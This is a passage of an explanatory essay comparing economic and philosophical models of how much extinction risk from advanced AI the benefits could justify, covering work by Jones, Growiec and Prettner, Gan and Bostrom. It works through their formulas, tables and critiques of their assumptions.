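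Adding a cap on delay can make a cap on risk impossible to meet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that must keep its monthly risk below a ceiling of roughly this size and, so that no rival overtakes it, must reach each level of capability at most 12 months later than it would at full speed. Without new safety research, the final model's risk would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. With all the company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The company has at most 30 months, made up of 18 months of development at full speed plus the permitted delay. It can meet both caps only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the model assumes, and nobody has measured that productivity.

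If safety research is productive enough, the company can do the safety work first and then follow the full-speed schedule, reaching every level of capability the same number of months late. Its computing power keeps growing during the delay, so development takes a smaller share of it and leaves more for safety research. In the case that Gan highlights, where safety research is only just productive enough for this plan, the total risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. He does not combine the two results into one score. The risks are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they illustrate how the rules work and are not forecasts.

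A regulator can also limit the loss of benefits and minimise the risk within that limit. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) sets the limit at 11.5% of the value of the services customers would have received during the 18 months of development. Moving the computing power behind those lost services into safety research, mostly early on, cuts the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if full speed is less dangerous than the group supposes. Even the lowest risk achievable within the limit may be one that nobody would accept.

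### Putting safety before everything else

Under a strict priority for safety, a government chooses the policy with the lowest risk and considers benefits only to break a tie. In the example, the government builds nothing. Taken literally, Yampolskiy's remark that there is no such thing as partial safety leads to this rule. The best argument for it is that nobody can reverse extinction or compensate the victims. The rule also guards against gradual bargaining, in which people use each new commercial benefit to justify a little more danger.

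If benefits only break ties between equally risky policies, they would in practice never count, because two policies almost never carry exactly the same risk. A policy that lowered the risk by one in a trillion would be preferred even if it meant giving up every medical use of AI. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley raise a similar objection to policies that treat the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad. A government with such a policy might build sealed underground colonies to restart civilisation, and pay for them by cutting pensions and medical care. Shulman and Thornley argue that no democratic government could keep this up, because most voters do not care that much about people who may never exist.

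Maximin, a different rule, also leads to not building. Under maximin, the government compares the worst outcome of each policy and chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probability. If not building were no longer possible, a strict priority for safety would favour limited systems, because they carry the lowest remaining risk. Maximin would not favour any of the other four policies, since all of them could end in the same catastrophe.

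The rule makes most sense when people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, a situation called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. Sunstein (2024) discusses AI as a possible case in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, and borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option either pays you $100 or gets you shot, and the other either pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second option is clearly wiser, because an extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot.

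The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable only in special circumstances, chiefly when the chooser cannot rely on any probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. Extinction meets the last of these conditions, and the wide spread of expert estimates partly meets the first. The second is much more doubtful, because although a healthy and wealthy person might care little about what AI could add, someone with an incurable disease might care about it more than anything else.

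Sunstein also objects that precautions can be very costly, prevent enormous benefits (which he calls "miracles"), and create uncertain risks of their own. When they create such risks, the rule may give no reason to choose one option over another. For example, if a natural pandemic could also wipe out humanity, and advanced AI might stop it, the worst outcome is extinction whether or not anyone builds AI. His earlier essay *Maximin* concludes that the rule is generally a bad one for regulators, because it is likely to reduce people's wellbeing.

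A milder rule considers a range of probabilities instead of ignoring them. The government scores each policy using the highest risk it finds plausible, then picks the policy with the best score. Suppose L is 1,000, but every risk in the table could be up to ten times higher than estimated. The scores are then those in the column for L = 10,000, and the best policy is limited systems instead of long testing. This seems a better response to uncertainty about AI than maximin, because it favours caution without letting the mere possibility of disaster outweigh everything else.

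### Measures that serve both goals

Yampolskiy's practical suggestion is a midpoint between obedience and independent judgement, where people give up some capability in return for some control. Taylor & Francis' *Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, a summary of his book, adds that he wants AI to be transparent, to have limits, and to let people undo its changes. In the table, giving up capability means moving from full systems to limited ones, which lowers the risk by 0.9 percentage points and the benefit by 50 points. This compromise does not maximise the benefit, and Yampolskiy does not say how to find the right balance.

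Other measures can improve safety without giving up benefits. If better tests reduced the risk of full systems from 1% to 0.4%, a government with a risk cap of 0.5% could get 90 points of benefit instead of 40. Some ordinary engineering also improves both safety and usefulness. For example, customers will pay for a programming assistant that no longer deletes the wrong files, which is also a safer one.

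*Position* (2025) argues that both safety and innovation would gain from a proposed law requiring leading AI companies to release small "analog" versions of their largest models. Outside researchers could study the small model, and any method they found for inspecting or steering it could help with large models of the same family. But if discoveries transfer that easily, attackers could also use the small model to practise. Whether the law would help both goals therefore depends on whether defenders or attackers learn more from the small models.

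Defences against pandemics are a more secure example, because they are worth having even if AI never helps anyone to make a biological weapon. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. That is more than they expect their recommended measures to cost, even without counting any protection against engineered diseases.

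When the risk is very high, slowing down can also increase the expected benefit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that people have to avoid the risks of AI if they want to enjoy the abundance it could bring. This effect is small at the low risks in the table. Even if people receive the benefit only when no catastrophe happens, fast release has an expected benefit of 95 points, compared with 89 for long testing.

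At the risks in Gan's first model, the slower plan is safer and also delivers more value on average, if a catastrophe would end all services at the start. Customers have a 25% chance of escaping catastrophe at full speed and a 92% chance under the slower plan, which gives them 87% of the services. The slower plan would therefore deliver about 80% of the full value on average, compared with 25% at full speed. So people who think the risk is high have less of a conflict between reducing risk and gaining benefits than people who think it is low.

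### How much to spend on safety

Reducing risk usually costs money, and the economist Charles Jones has tried to calculate how much is worth paying. In an earlier model, he asked how much risk of extinction would be acceptable in order to develop AI at all. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), he assumes that AI is coming and asks what share of national income should go to making it safer.

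He starts from the value of a statistical life, the sum people or governments will pay to prevent one expected death. American agencies use about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than America's annual gross domestic product (GDP) per person of about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year. This is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, and they should pay less for measures that remove only part of it.

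During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States lost almost 4% of GDP as people stayed at home to avoid a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. The comparison shows that a society will accept a large economic loss to avoid a risk of this size, but Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount to give up.

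Even a society that values life very highly will usually stop before it has removed all the risk, because further reductions would cost more than they are worth. Suppose people face a 1% risk of death and each value a reduction of 0.1 percentage points at $10,000. A first programme costs $1,000 per person and removes 0.4 points, worth $40,000. A second costs $5,000 per person and removes 0.2 points, worth $20,000. A third costs $15,000 per person but removes only 0.1 points, worth $10,000, so they fund the first two and accept the remaining 0.4% risk.

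Jones expresses this stopping point as an equation:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income that people spend on safety, and δ is the risk that remains at that level of spending. η is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. v is the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption. If that life is valued at ten million dollars, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, v is about 180. With a risk of 1% and a cautious 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of their income on safety.

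The full model allows spending to become less effective as it rises. Its main case assumes a 1% risk over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. No amount of money can remove 0.5 percentage points of this remaining risk, and removing the other 0.17 would cost too much.

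The answer varies widely with the assumptions:

| Change from the main case | Best share of GDP to spend each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

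Because nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In 65% of the runs it was at least 1% of GDP, which Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts at more than $310 billion a year. In 33% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. None of the runs gave weight to future generations.

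These percentages are too high in the March 2025 version of the paper, because the formula counts the safety that ten years of spending buys but the cost of only one year. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. With all ten years of cost included, the first dollar in the main case buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is nothing. The random runs use the same formula, so their results are probably too high as well.

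Spending at least 1% of GDP may still be right, because Jones's main case uses a very pessimistic assumption, that halving the removable risk would take a full year of American output, about $31 trillion. Shulman and Thornley consider a much cheaper programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, at no more than $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to cut the chance of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $646 billion even at a low value of life and a high discount rate. If spending on AI safety worked about as well, the best level of spending in Jones's model, with the full cost included, would be between 1% and 2% of GDP a year. The result depends mainly on how much each dollar reduces the risk, and Shulman and Thornley's figure for that is a judgement, as Jones's is.

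Governments spend far less than this kind of calculation recommends, even on risks they understand well. In *Existential AI risk*, a published reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) estimates that about $3 billion of American spending on asteroid defence cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population within ten years by 12 in a million. This implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for people's remaining lives a decade from now.

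The figure might be low because people do not regard extinction as equal to the sum of all the individual deaths, or because they find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Chevalier also points out that a country which deflects an asteroid protects everyone, so other countries can let that country pay. The same is true of AI safety, with the added danger that some countries may speed up their AI development while others hold back. A good argument for spending more may therefore not be enough to make governments do it, though this does not show that the low spending is right.

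The safety budget may also be impossible to separate from the pace of AI development. Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. If the most effective safety measure is to build AI more slowly, its main drawback is that people receive the benefits later or never, and Jones's safety budget does not include that loss.

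## How high a risk of extinction would the gains from AI justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones weighs faster economic growth and longer lives against a chance of human extinction. The highest risk worth taking ranges from about 1% to 99%, depending mostly on assumptions about how much rich people gain from becoming richer and whether AI would also lengthen lives.

### Growth against a yearly risk

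Suppose people can switch on an advanced AI and later switch it off for good. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, and the AI has a probability d of killing everyone each year. Once it is off, consumption stays constant and the risk ends. To simplify the mathematics, Jones treats all the growth and all the risk as arriving at once, so the only decision is how many years, T, to run the AI.

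If people start with consumption c₀, they end with c = c₀ × e^(gT), and their chance of surviving is e^(−dT). Let u(c) be the welfare that a person gets from a year of life with consumption c, counting death as zero. A planner who wants the highest expected welfare chooses T to maximise:

e^(−dT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

The size of the population and the length of the future affect the gains and the losses equally, so they cancel out. Running the AI slightly longer costs d × u(c) per year, the welfare lost if everyone dies multiplied by the chance that they do. It gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption. The AI is therefore worth running as long as:

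u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) < g ÷ d

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American. The value of a statistical life is around $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year.

If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, g ÷ d is 10, so the AI is worth switching on. In the first year, people gain 0.10 and take a 1% chance of losing something worth 6, an expected loss of 0.06. At a yearly risk of 2%, the expected loss is 0.12, which is more than the gain, so they should never switch it on. Jones made up both risks for illustration, but he points out that nobody knows enough to rule out either.

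Even at 1%, people should eventually stop, because the value of a year of life rises as they grow richer and in the end reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on relative risk aversion, which economists write as γ:

γ = −c × u″(c) ÷ u′(c)

Here u″(c) is the rate at which u′(c) changes as consumption rises. Jones uses functions in which γ is the same at every level of consumption. Doubling consumption then makes an extra dollar worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. In the table, today's average American consumption is set to 1, and a year of life today is worth 6 under every function.

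| Relative risk aversion | Welfare from a year of life | Consumption when the AI stops | Years of running | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times as high as today. The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to get there. The expected gain is modest for that risk, because a 67% chance of a welfare of 10 is worth 6.7, compared with 6 for leaving the AI off. When risk aversion is 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption rises by only 57%. Welfare can then never exceed 7, however rich people become, so the planner has much less to gain from risking extinction.

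People with different incomes can also reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. If risk aversion is 2 and the yearly risk is 2%, the AI is worth running for anyone who consumes less than about $34,000 a year, provided the growth reaches them, but the average American should refuse it. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article by the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Jones says that poorer countries may tolerate more risk for this reason, and that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

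### The highest one-off risk worth taking

People may not be able to switch off a superintelligent system after four and a half years, so in Jones's second model they decide once whether to use AI permanently or never. If AI causes extinction, it does so at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. Each person has a 1% chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and the planner discounts the future by a further 1% a year after allowing for births. Together, these two rates make future welfare count for 2% less with each year that passes.

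The result is a risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still worthwhile in the model. Jones calculates it for an AI that raises growth to 10% and for one that immediately makes everyone infinitely rich, an extreme version of what economists call a singularity. In both cases he also considers AI halving the death rate, which would double life expectancy to 200 years.

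| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1% for infinite consumption can be worked out by hand. When risk aversion is 2, infinite wealth raises welfare from 6 a year to the ceiling of 7. If welfare would otherwise stay at 6 forever, people should accept a risk p up to the point where (1 − p) × 7 = 6, which gives p = 1/7.

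But without AI, people would still grow richer by 2% a year, and their welfare would approach the ceiling of 7. The gap below the ceiling is 1/c, so it shrinks by 2% a year. A constant gap of 1, discounted at 2% a year and added up over all time, comes to 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50. A gap that starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% a year comes to 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02), or 25. Ordinary growth would thus deliver half of what the AI offers, which halves the cutoff from 1/7 to 1/14, or 7.1%.

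The cutoff is 4.9% for 10% growth and only about two percentage points higher for infinite consumption, because 10% growth soon brings people close to the ceiling on welfare. With a risk aversion of 1.01, the ceiling is much higher, so welfare can rise from 6 to 106 and the cutoff for infinite consumption is 93%. At a risk aversion of 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and in the model a singularity is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and most economists who study such choices assume a value above 1.

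### Why longer lives change the answer more than wealth

Halving the death rate raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 29% when risk aversion is 2. Almost all of the 29% comes from longer lives, since the cutoff in Jones's formula would still be 26% if AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%.

Extra wealth can only slightly improve years of life that are already nearly as good as they can be, while better health adds more years. Jones says that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", because both change how much life there is. A person who has a 1% yearly chance of dying and discounts the future by 1% a year has the equivalent of 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50, years ahead. If the yearly chance of dying falls to 0.5%, that rises to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain, so even someone with no interest in money would accept an extinction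 risk of up to 25% in exchange for this fall in mortality.

At a risk aversion of 2, a planner who estimates a 10% one-off risk of extinction should reject an AI that only makes people richer, even infinitely richer, but accept one that also doubles their life expectancy.

In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner argue that people can partly or even fully make up for individual deaths by having children, but that nothing makes up for extinction. On that view, a lower death rate justifies less extinction risk than Jones calculates.

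A lower discount rate gives more weight to future people, which makes wealth a weaker reason to take the risk. With risk aversion of 2, lowering the overall discount rate from 2% to 0.55% reduces the highest extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. This cutoff approaches zero as the discount rate does, because most future generations would be rich even without AI. For them, AI would only make wealth arrive sooner, while extinction would prevent them all from living.

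When AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, because every future generation would live longer and the planner now cares about nearly all of them. Part of the increase comes from Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays the same, so that a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In his simpler example, a fixed number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling the length of life then doubles the population once, and the cutoff is 50%. This is still far higher than any cutoff for wealth alone when risk aversion is 2 or 3.

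### A model that allows almost no risk

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a much more cautious result in the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their baseline, they assume that an AI that takes over the economy raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, that risk aversion is 1.5 and that the discount rate is 3%. Under these assumptions, the planner accepts a one-off risk at the moment of takeover only if it is below 0.28%.

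Their cutoff is lower than Jones's even though they assume faster growth and risk aversion below 2. The table starts from Jones's model without health gains, sets risk aversion at 1.5, and then replaces his other assumptions with theirs one at a time, keeping each earlier change.

| Assumption changed | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| AI raises growth to 30%, not 10% | 14.1% |
| Growth without AI is 1.75%, not 2% | 14.9% |
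| The discount rate is 3%, not 2% | 15.8% |
| A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, not 6 | 0.28% |

The whole difference comes from the value assigned to being alive. Growiec and Prettner set welfare at zero when consumption falls to the subsistence minimum, and their published results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level of consumption and a risk aversion of 1.5, people already enjoy 99.5% of the greatest possible welfare, so even infinite wealth could justify only a tiny risk of extinction.

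This is hard to reconcile with how people behave. If the average American consumes $40,000 a year, the subsistence minimum would be less than a dollar a year, and a year of life would be worth about $17 million. Jones's figure of $250,000 has better support, because it comes from what people and governments pay to avoid small risks of death. An earlier version of Growiec and Prettner's paper used a risk aversion of 2 and found a cutoff of one in 100,000, which implicitly valued a year of life at about 47,000 years of consumption. Jones avoids this by adjusting his welfare function so that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption at every level of risk aversion.

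The two papers also treat health differently. Growiec and Prettner's baseline includes no health gains, but if AI also cut the yearly death rate by half a percentage point, their cutoff would rise from 0.28% to about 17%, even with the very high value of life they assume. They accept that such gains would favour going ahead, but reply that AI probably creates far more extinction risk than it could remove. That reply addresses the hope that AI would protect humanity from asteroids or pandemics, but not Jones's argument, which is about cures for common diseases such as cancer.

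Even more strangely, with their discount rate of 3%, the planner who refuses a 0.3% chance of immediate extinction would accept an AI that is certain to kill everyone 196 years after the takeover. All the welfare after that date counts for less than 0.3% of the total. If a year of life were worth 6 years of consumption, certain extinction would be acceptable after only about 63 years. People who think that lives in the 23rd century matter about as much as lives today should therefore distrust both results.

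Growiec and Prettner also consider a continuing risk that rises with consumption. The hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth raises it by the same amount every year and extinction is eventually certain. They write that the planner would accept a risk extremely close to zero, so their conclusion that the planner would never accept such an AI is slightly too strong. Under their assumptions, the highest acceptable hazard rate starts at roughly 0.004% a year, or 1 in 23,000. In another version, where the hazard rate rises and then levels off, the highest acceptable level is about 0.009% a year.

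### What people would give up to remove the risk

If nobody can stop AI development, the planner can still ask how much to pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner compare a risky AI with a perfectly safe one and calculate what share of consumption people would give up, every year forever, for the safe one. They use log utility because it produces the lowest answers. At higher levels of risk aversion, the planner either refuses to build the AI or would give up almost everything to make it safe.

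| Danger removed | Share of consumption given up every year |
|---|---|
| A 10% risk of extinction at takeover | 87.5% |
| A 10% risk at takeover and another 10% risk 50 years later | 93.9% |
| A 1% risk at takeover and another 1% risk 50 years later | 25% |
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |

The first result can be calculated directly. With log utility and a 3% discount rate, the average discounted welfare of a future with safe AI is the logarithm of today's consumption (10.76) plus the growth rate divided by the discount rate (0.30 ÷ 0.03), or 20.76. A 10% risk of losing that future lowers expected welfare by 2.08. Cutting consumption to a fraction k of its level in every year changes welfare by ln k, so to avoid the risk people would accept cuts up to the point where ln k equals −2.08, which leaves them with 12.5% of their consumption.

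These shares are so large because people would pay mostly out of future wealth. An economy that grows by 30% a year becomes eight times as large in about seven years, so people who gave up 87.5% of their consumption would be only seven years behind where they would have been. The first years would still be very hard, since the average American would have to live on about $5,000 a year. The result is therefore of little use for estimating how much a government could spend on safety now, before the growth begins.

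Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. Their figures support some increase, because even with 1% risks the planner would give up more than 10% of consumption at every growth and discount rate they tried. But each figure is the most the planner would give up for complete safety, and money may not be able to buy that.

### Assumptions that can change the answer

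Jones's choice of zero gives implausible results for people with low incomes. When risk aversion is 2, welfare reaches zero at one seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. It reaches zero at about $11,000 when risk aversion is 3, and at about $100 with log utility. Billions of people live on less than $5,700 a year, and the function rates their lives as worse than death. This is plainly false, so a function fitted to the average American can't be used to decide for humanity as a whole. Jones himself notes reasons to doubt any estimate that values a year of life at less than a year's consumption, since nobody can enjoy consumption without being alive.

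In these models, relative risk aversion determines both how people spread consumption over their lives and how much risk of extinction they will accept in return for wealth. Growiec and Prettner warn that these two attitudes may differ, and that nobody knows how to combine the attitudes of billions of people into one number. Economists have estimated risk aversion from ordinary choices, such as how much people save. Those choices show that an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, but not whether welfare has a ceiling at a thousand times today's wealth.

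A commenter in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, an online discussion, asks why the ceiling should apply to digital people who could copy and redesign themselves. If it did not apply to them, wealth would justify more risk. The commenter also says that the model massively overvalues risky options because it leaves out how large humanity's future could be. Jones's results with a low discount rate partly answer the second point, since the cutoff for wealth alone then falls towards zero.

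In both models, welfare after a catastrophe is zero, which fits a quick and painless extinction, but some outcomes could be worse than death. If AI raises growth to 10% and risk aversion is 2, the cutoff is 4.9%. It falls to 2.6% if every catastrophe leaves people alive with a welfare of −6 a year, which is as far below zero as Americans' welfare is now above it. If only one catastrophe in ten is like this and the rest are extinction, the cutoff is 4.5%. If people instead survive every catastrophe with lives half as good as today's, it rises to 8.7%.

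The benefits of running the riskiest AI also depend on how well off people would be without it. Jones's first model assumes no growth at all after the AI stops. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online extension of Jones's paper, Houlden instead lets consumption grow by 2% a year after the AI is off. In one case, with risk aversion just above 1, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly risk, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. In another case, it is no longer worth switching the AI on.

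A safer kind of AI would similarly lower the one-off cutoff. At a risk aversion of 2, if limited systems could raise growth to 5% without any risk of extinction, the cutoff for moving to a system that offers 10% growth would fall from 4.9% to 1.7%.

Alternatives matter even more for health, because longer lives are the strongest reason to accept a high risk. The 29% cutoff assumes that the death rate would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve it in 20 years anyway, the cutoff falls to 12%. If limited AI systems could halve it immediately, extra growth would be the only remaining reason to take the risk, and the cutoff would be 4.3%. Alternatives matter most to people who hardly discount the future. In Jones's example with a fixed number of births, they would accept a 50% risk to double the length of every future life, but almost no risk to get that doubling a few decades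 earlier.

Jones also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. He writes that it may be best to wait while the risk is still falling, and that calculations like his apply once the risk can no longer be reduced. A 5% risk that is just worth taking under his model would therefore not be worth taking this year if a short delay could cut it to 1%.

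## Is it better to wait until AI is safer?

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people go on dying of disease and old age in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates how long a delay is worth those deaths. He argues that people alive today could gain from launching a superintelligent system fairly soon, even at a high risk of extinction. This surprised many readers because Bostrom became famous for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, especially in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

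### An operation that may kill the patient

Yampolskiy and others have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is misleading, because anyone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die if nothing changes. He compares it instead to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient has a small risk of dying each day, which adds up over time. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years. The patient can also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

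The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom leaves aside the impersonal view, which also counts the welfare of people who may or may not come to exist. His calculations therefore exclude the generations that extinction would prevent.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as:

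(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the cutoff would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the cutoff would rise to 67%.

Nobody has shown that people can live for centuries, but in a November 2026 interview Bostrom said his estimate of 1,200 to 1,400 years was perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound". IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that neither the interview nor the paper offers clinical evidence.

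The formula also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only 10% of people got it and the rest still had 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the cutoff 77%. If only 1% got it, the cutoff would be 25%, and the other 99% would face the risk without any benefit.

### When to stop waiting

If safety research keeps reducing the risk, the choice is no longer between now and never. Let P be the probability that a launch would kill everyone, and r the proportional rate at which P falls each year. Let m be the yearly chance that a person dies of something else before the launch. To simplify, suppose that only the long life after the launch matters. People alive today then want the best possible chance of being alive just after it. If the launch comes after t years, that chance is:

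e^(−mt) × (1 − P)

Waiting a little longer lowers P by r × P per year, which improves the odds of surviving the launch. In the same time, a share m of people die, and each of them loses a 1 − P chance of a long life. Waiting is therefore worthwhile while r × P is larger than m × (1 − P), and the best time to launch is when:

P ÷ (1 − P) = m ÷ r

A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a yearly death rate of 2.5%. If the risk falls by 10% a year, m ÷ r is 0.25, so people should launch when the risk reaches 20%. A risk that starts at 50% takes about 9 years to fall that far. Bostrom's full formula, which also includes the years before the launch, gives 9.4 years.

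Bostrom credits a similar model that Binder published in 2021. Binder asks what gives humanity the best chance of surviving, so m becomes the yearly chance of extinction from causes that a superintelligent system could prevent, such as engineered pandemics. Someone with an impersonal view would use this version. If we assume m is 0.1%, people should wait until the risk is about 1%, which takes about 39 years if the risk starts at 50%.

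| Launch date | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today survives to enjoy the benefits | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 9 years | 20% | 64% | 79% |
| After 39 years | 1% | 37% | 95% |

People who agree on every probability in the table can still disagree by 30 years about the best launch date. A 39-year delay would give humanity much better odds, but more than 60% of the people alive today would die before the launch.

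The rule also shows how fast safety must improve for any delay to be worthwhile. If the risk is 20%, r must be above 10% a year when m is 2.5%, but only above 0.4% when m is 0.1%. If the risk is 5%, these thresholds rise to about 48% and 2%. On the impersonal view, then, even slow progress in safety research justifies waiting.

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% is too high for short delays. It implies about 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. Most people are still far from old age, so the rate is low now and will rise as they get older. Lowering the rate to 1% changes the launch time under the rule from 9 years, at a risk of 20%, to 17 years, at a risk of 9%. The paper therefore overstates what people alive today would lose from a delay of a decade or so.

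### What makes the best delay longer or shorter

Bostrom adds further assumptions one at a time, so each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The delays come from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the cutoffs in the second column follow from its formulas.

| Assumption added | Risk cutoff if safety never improves | Delay if risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year | Delay if risk starts at 50% and falls 1% a year | Delay if risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year | Delay if risk starts at 50% and falls 50% a year |
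|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 97% | 8 months | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| The discount rate is 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | None | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years matter less in a longer life | 61% | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting future years has the largest effect on the cutoff. At 3% a year, 40 years of life are worth about 18 years today, and 1,400 years are worth only about 33. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, rather than 35 times as much, and the cutoff falls from 97% to 44%. If life is better after the launch, that ratio rises again.

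The last row accounts for people who would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom uses a typical level of this caution from health economics, at which a person would accept at most a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling the discounted value of their life. Someone without this caution would accept up to 50%.

In most cases, the best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If the risk falls very slowly, waiting achieves little. If it halves every year, most of the reduction happens within four years, and the risk at launch is about 4%. If it falls by 10% a year, with all four assumptions in place, the risk at launch is still 21%.

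Better medicine would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that ordinary research would soon cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years. A commenter on the forum objected that the paper never estimates how likely this is, although it could change the answer more than almost anything else. Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine would justify a longer delay, but said progress so far has been slow.

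The best launch date also depends on a person's age and health. Someone with a 20% yearly chance of dying should, by the simple rule, accept a launch at a risk of 67% if the risk is falling by 10% a year. A healthy 20-year-old can wait for decades. Bostrom argues that policies that prioritise the worst off should favour an earlier launch, since old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. This argument holds only if they share in the benefits.

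### Pausing once the system exists

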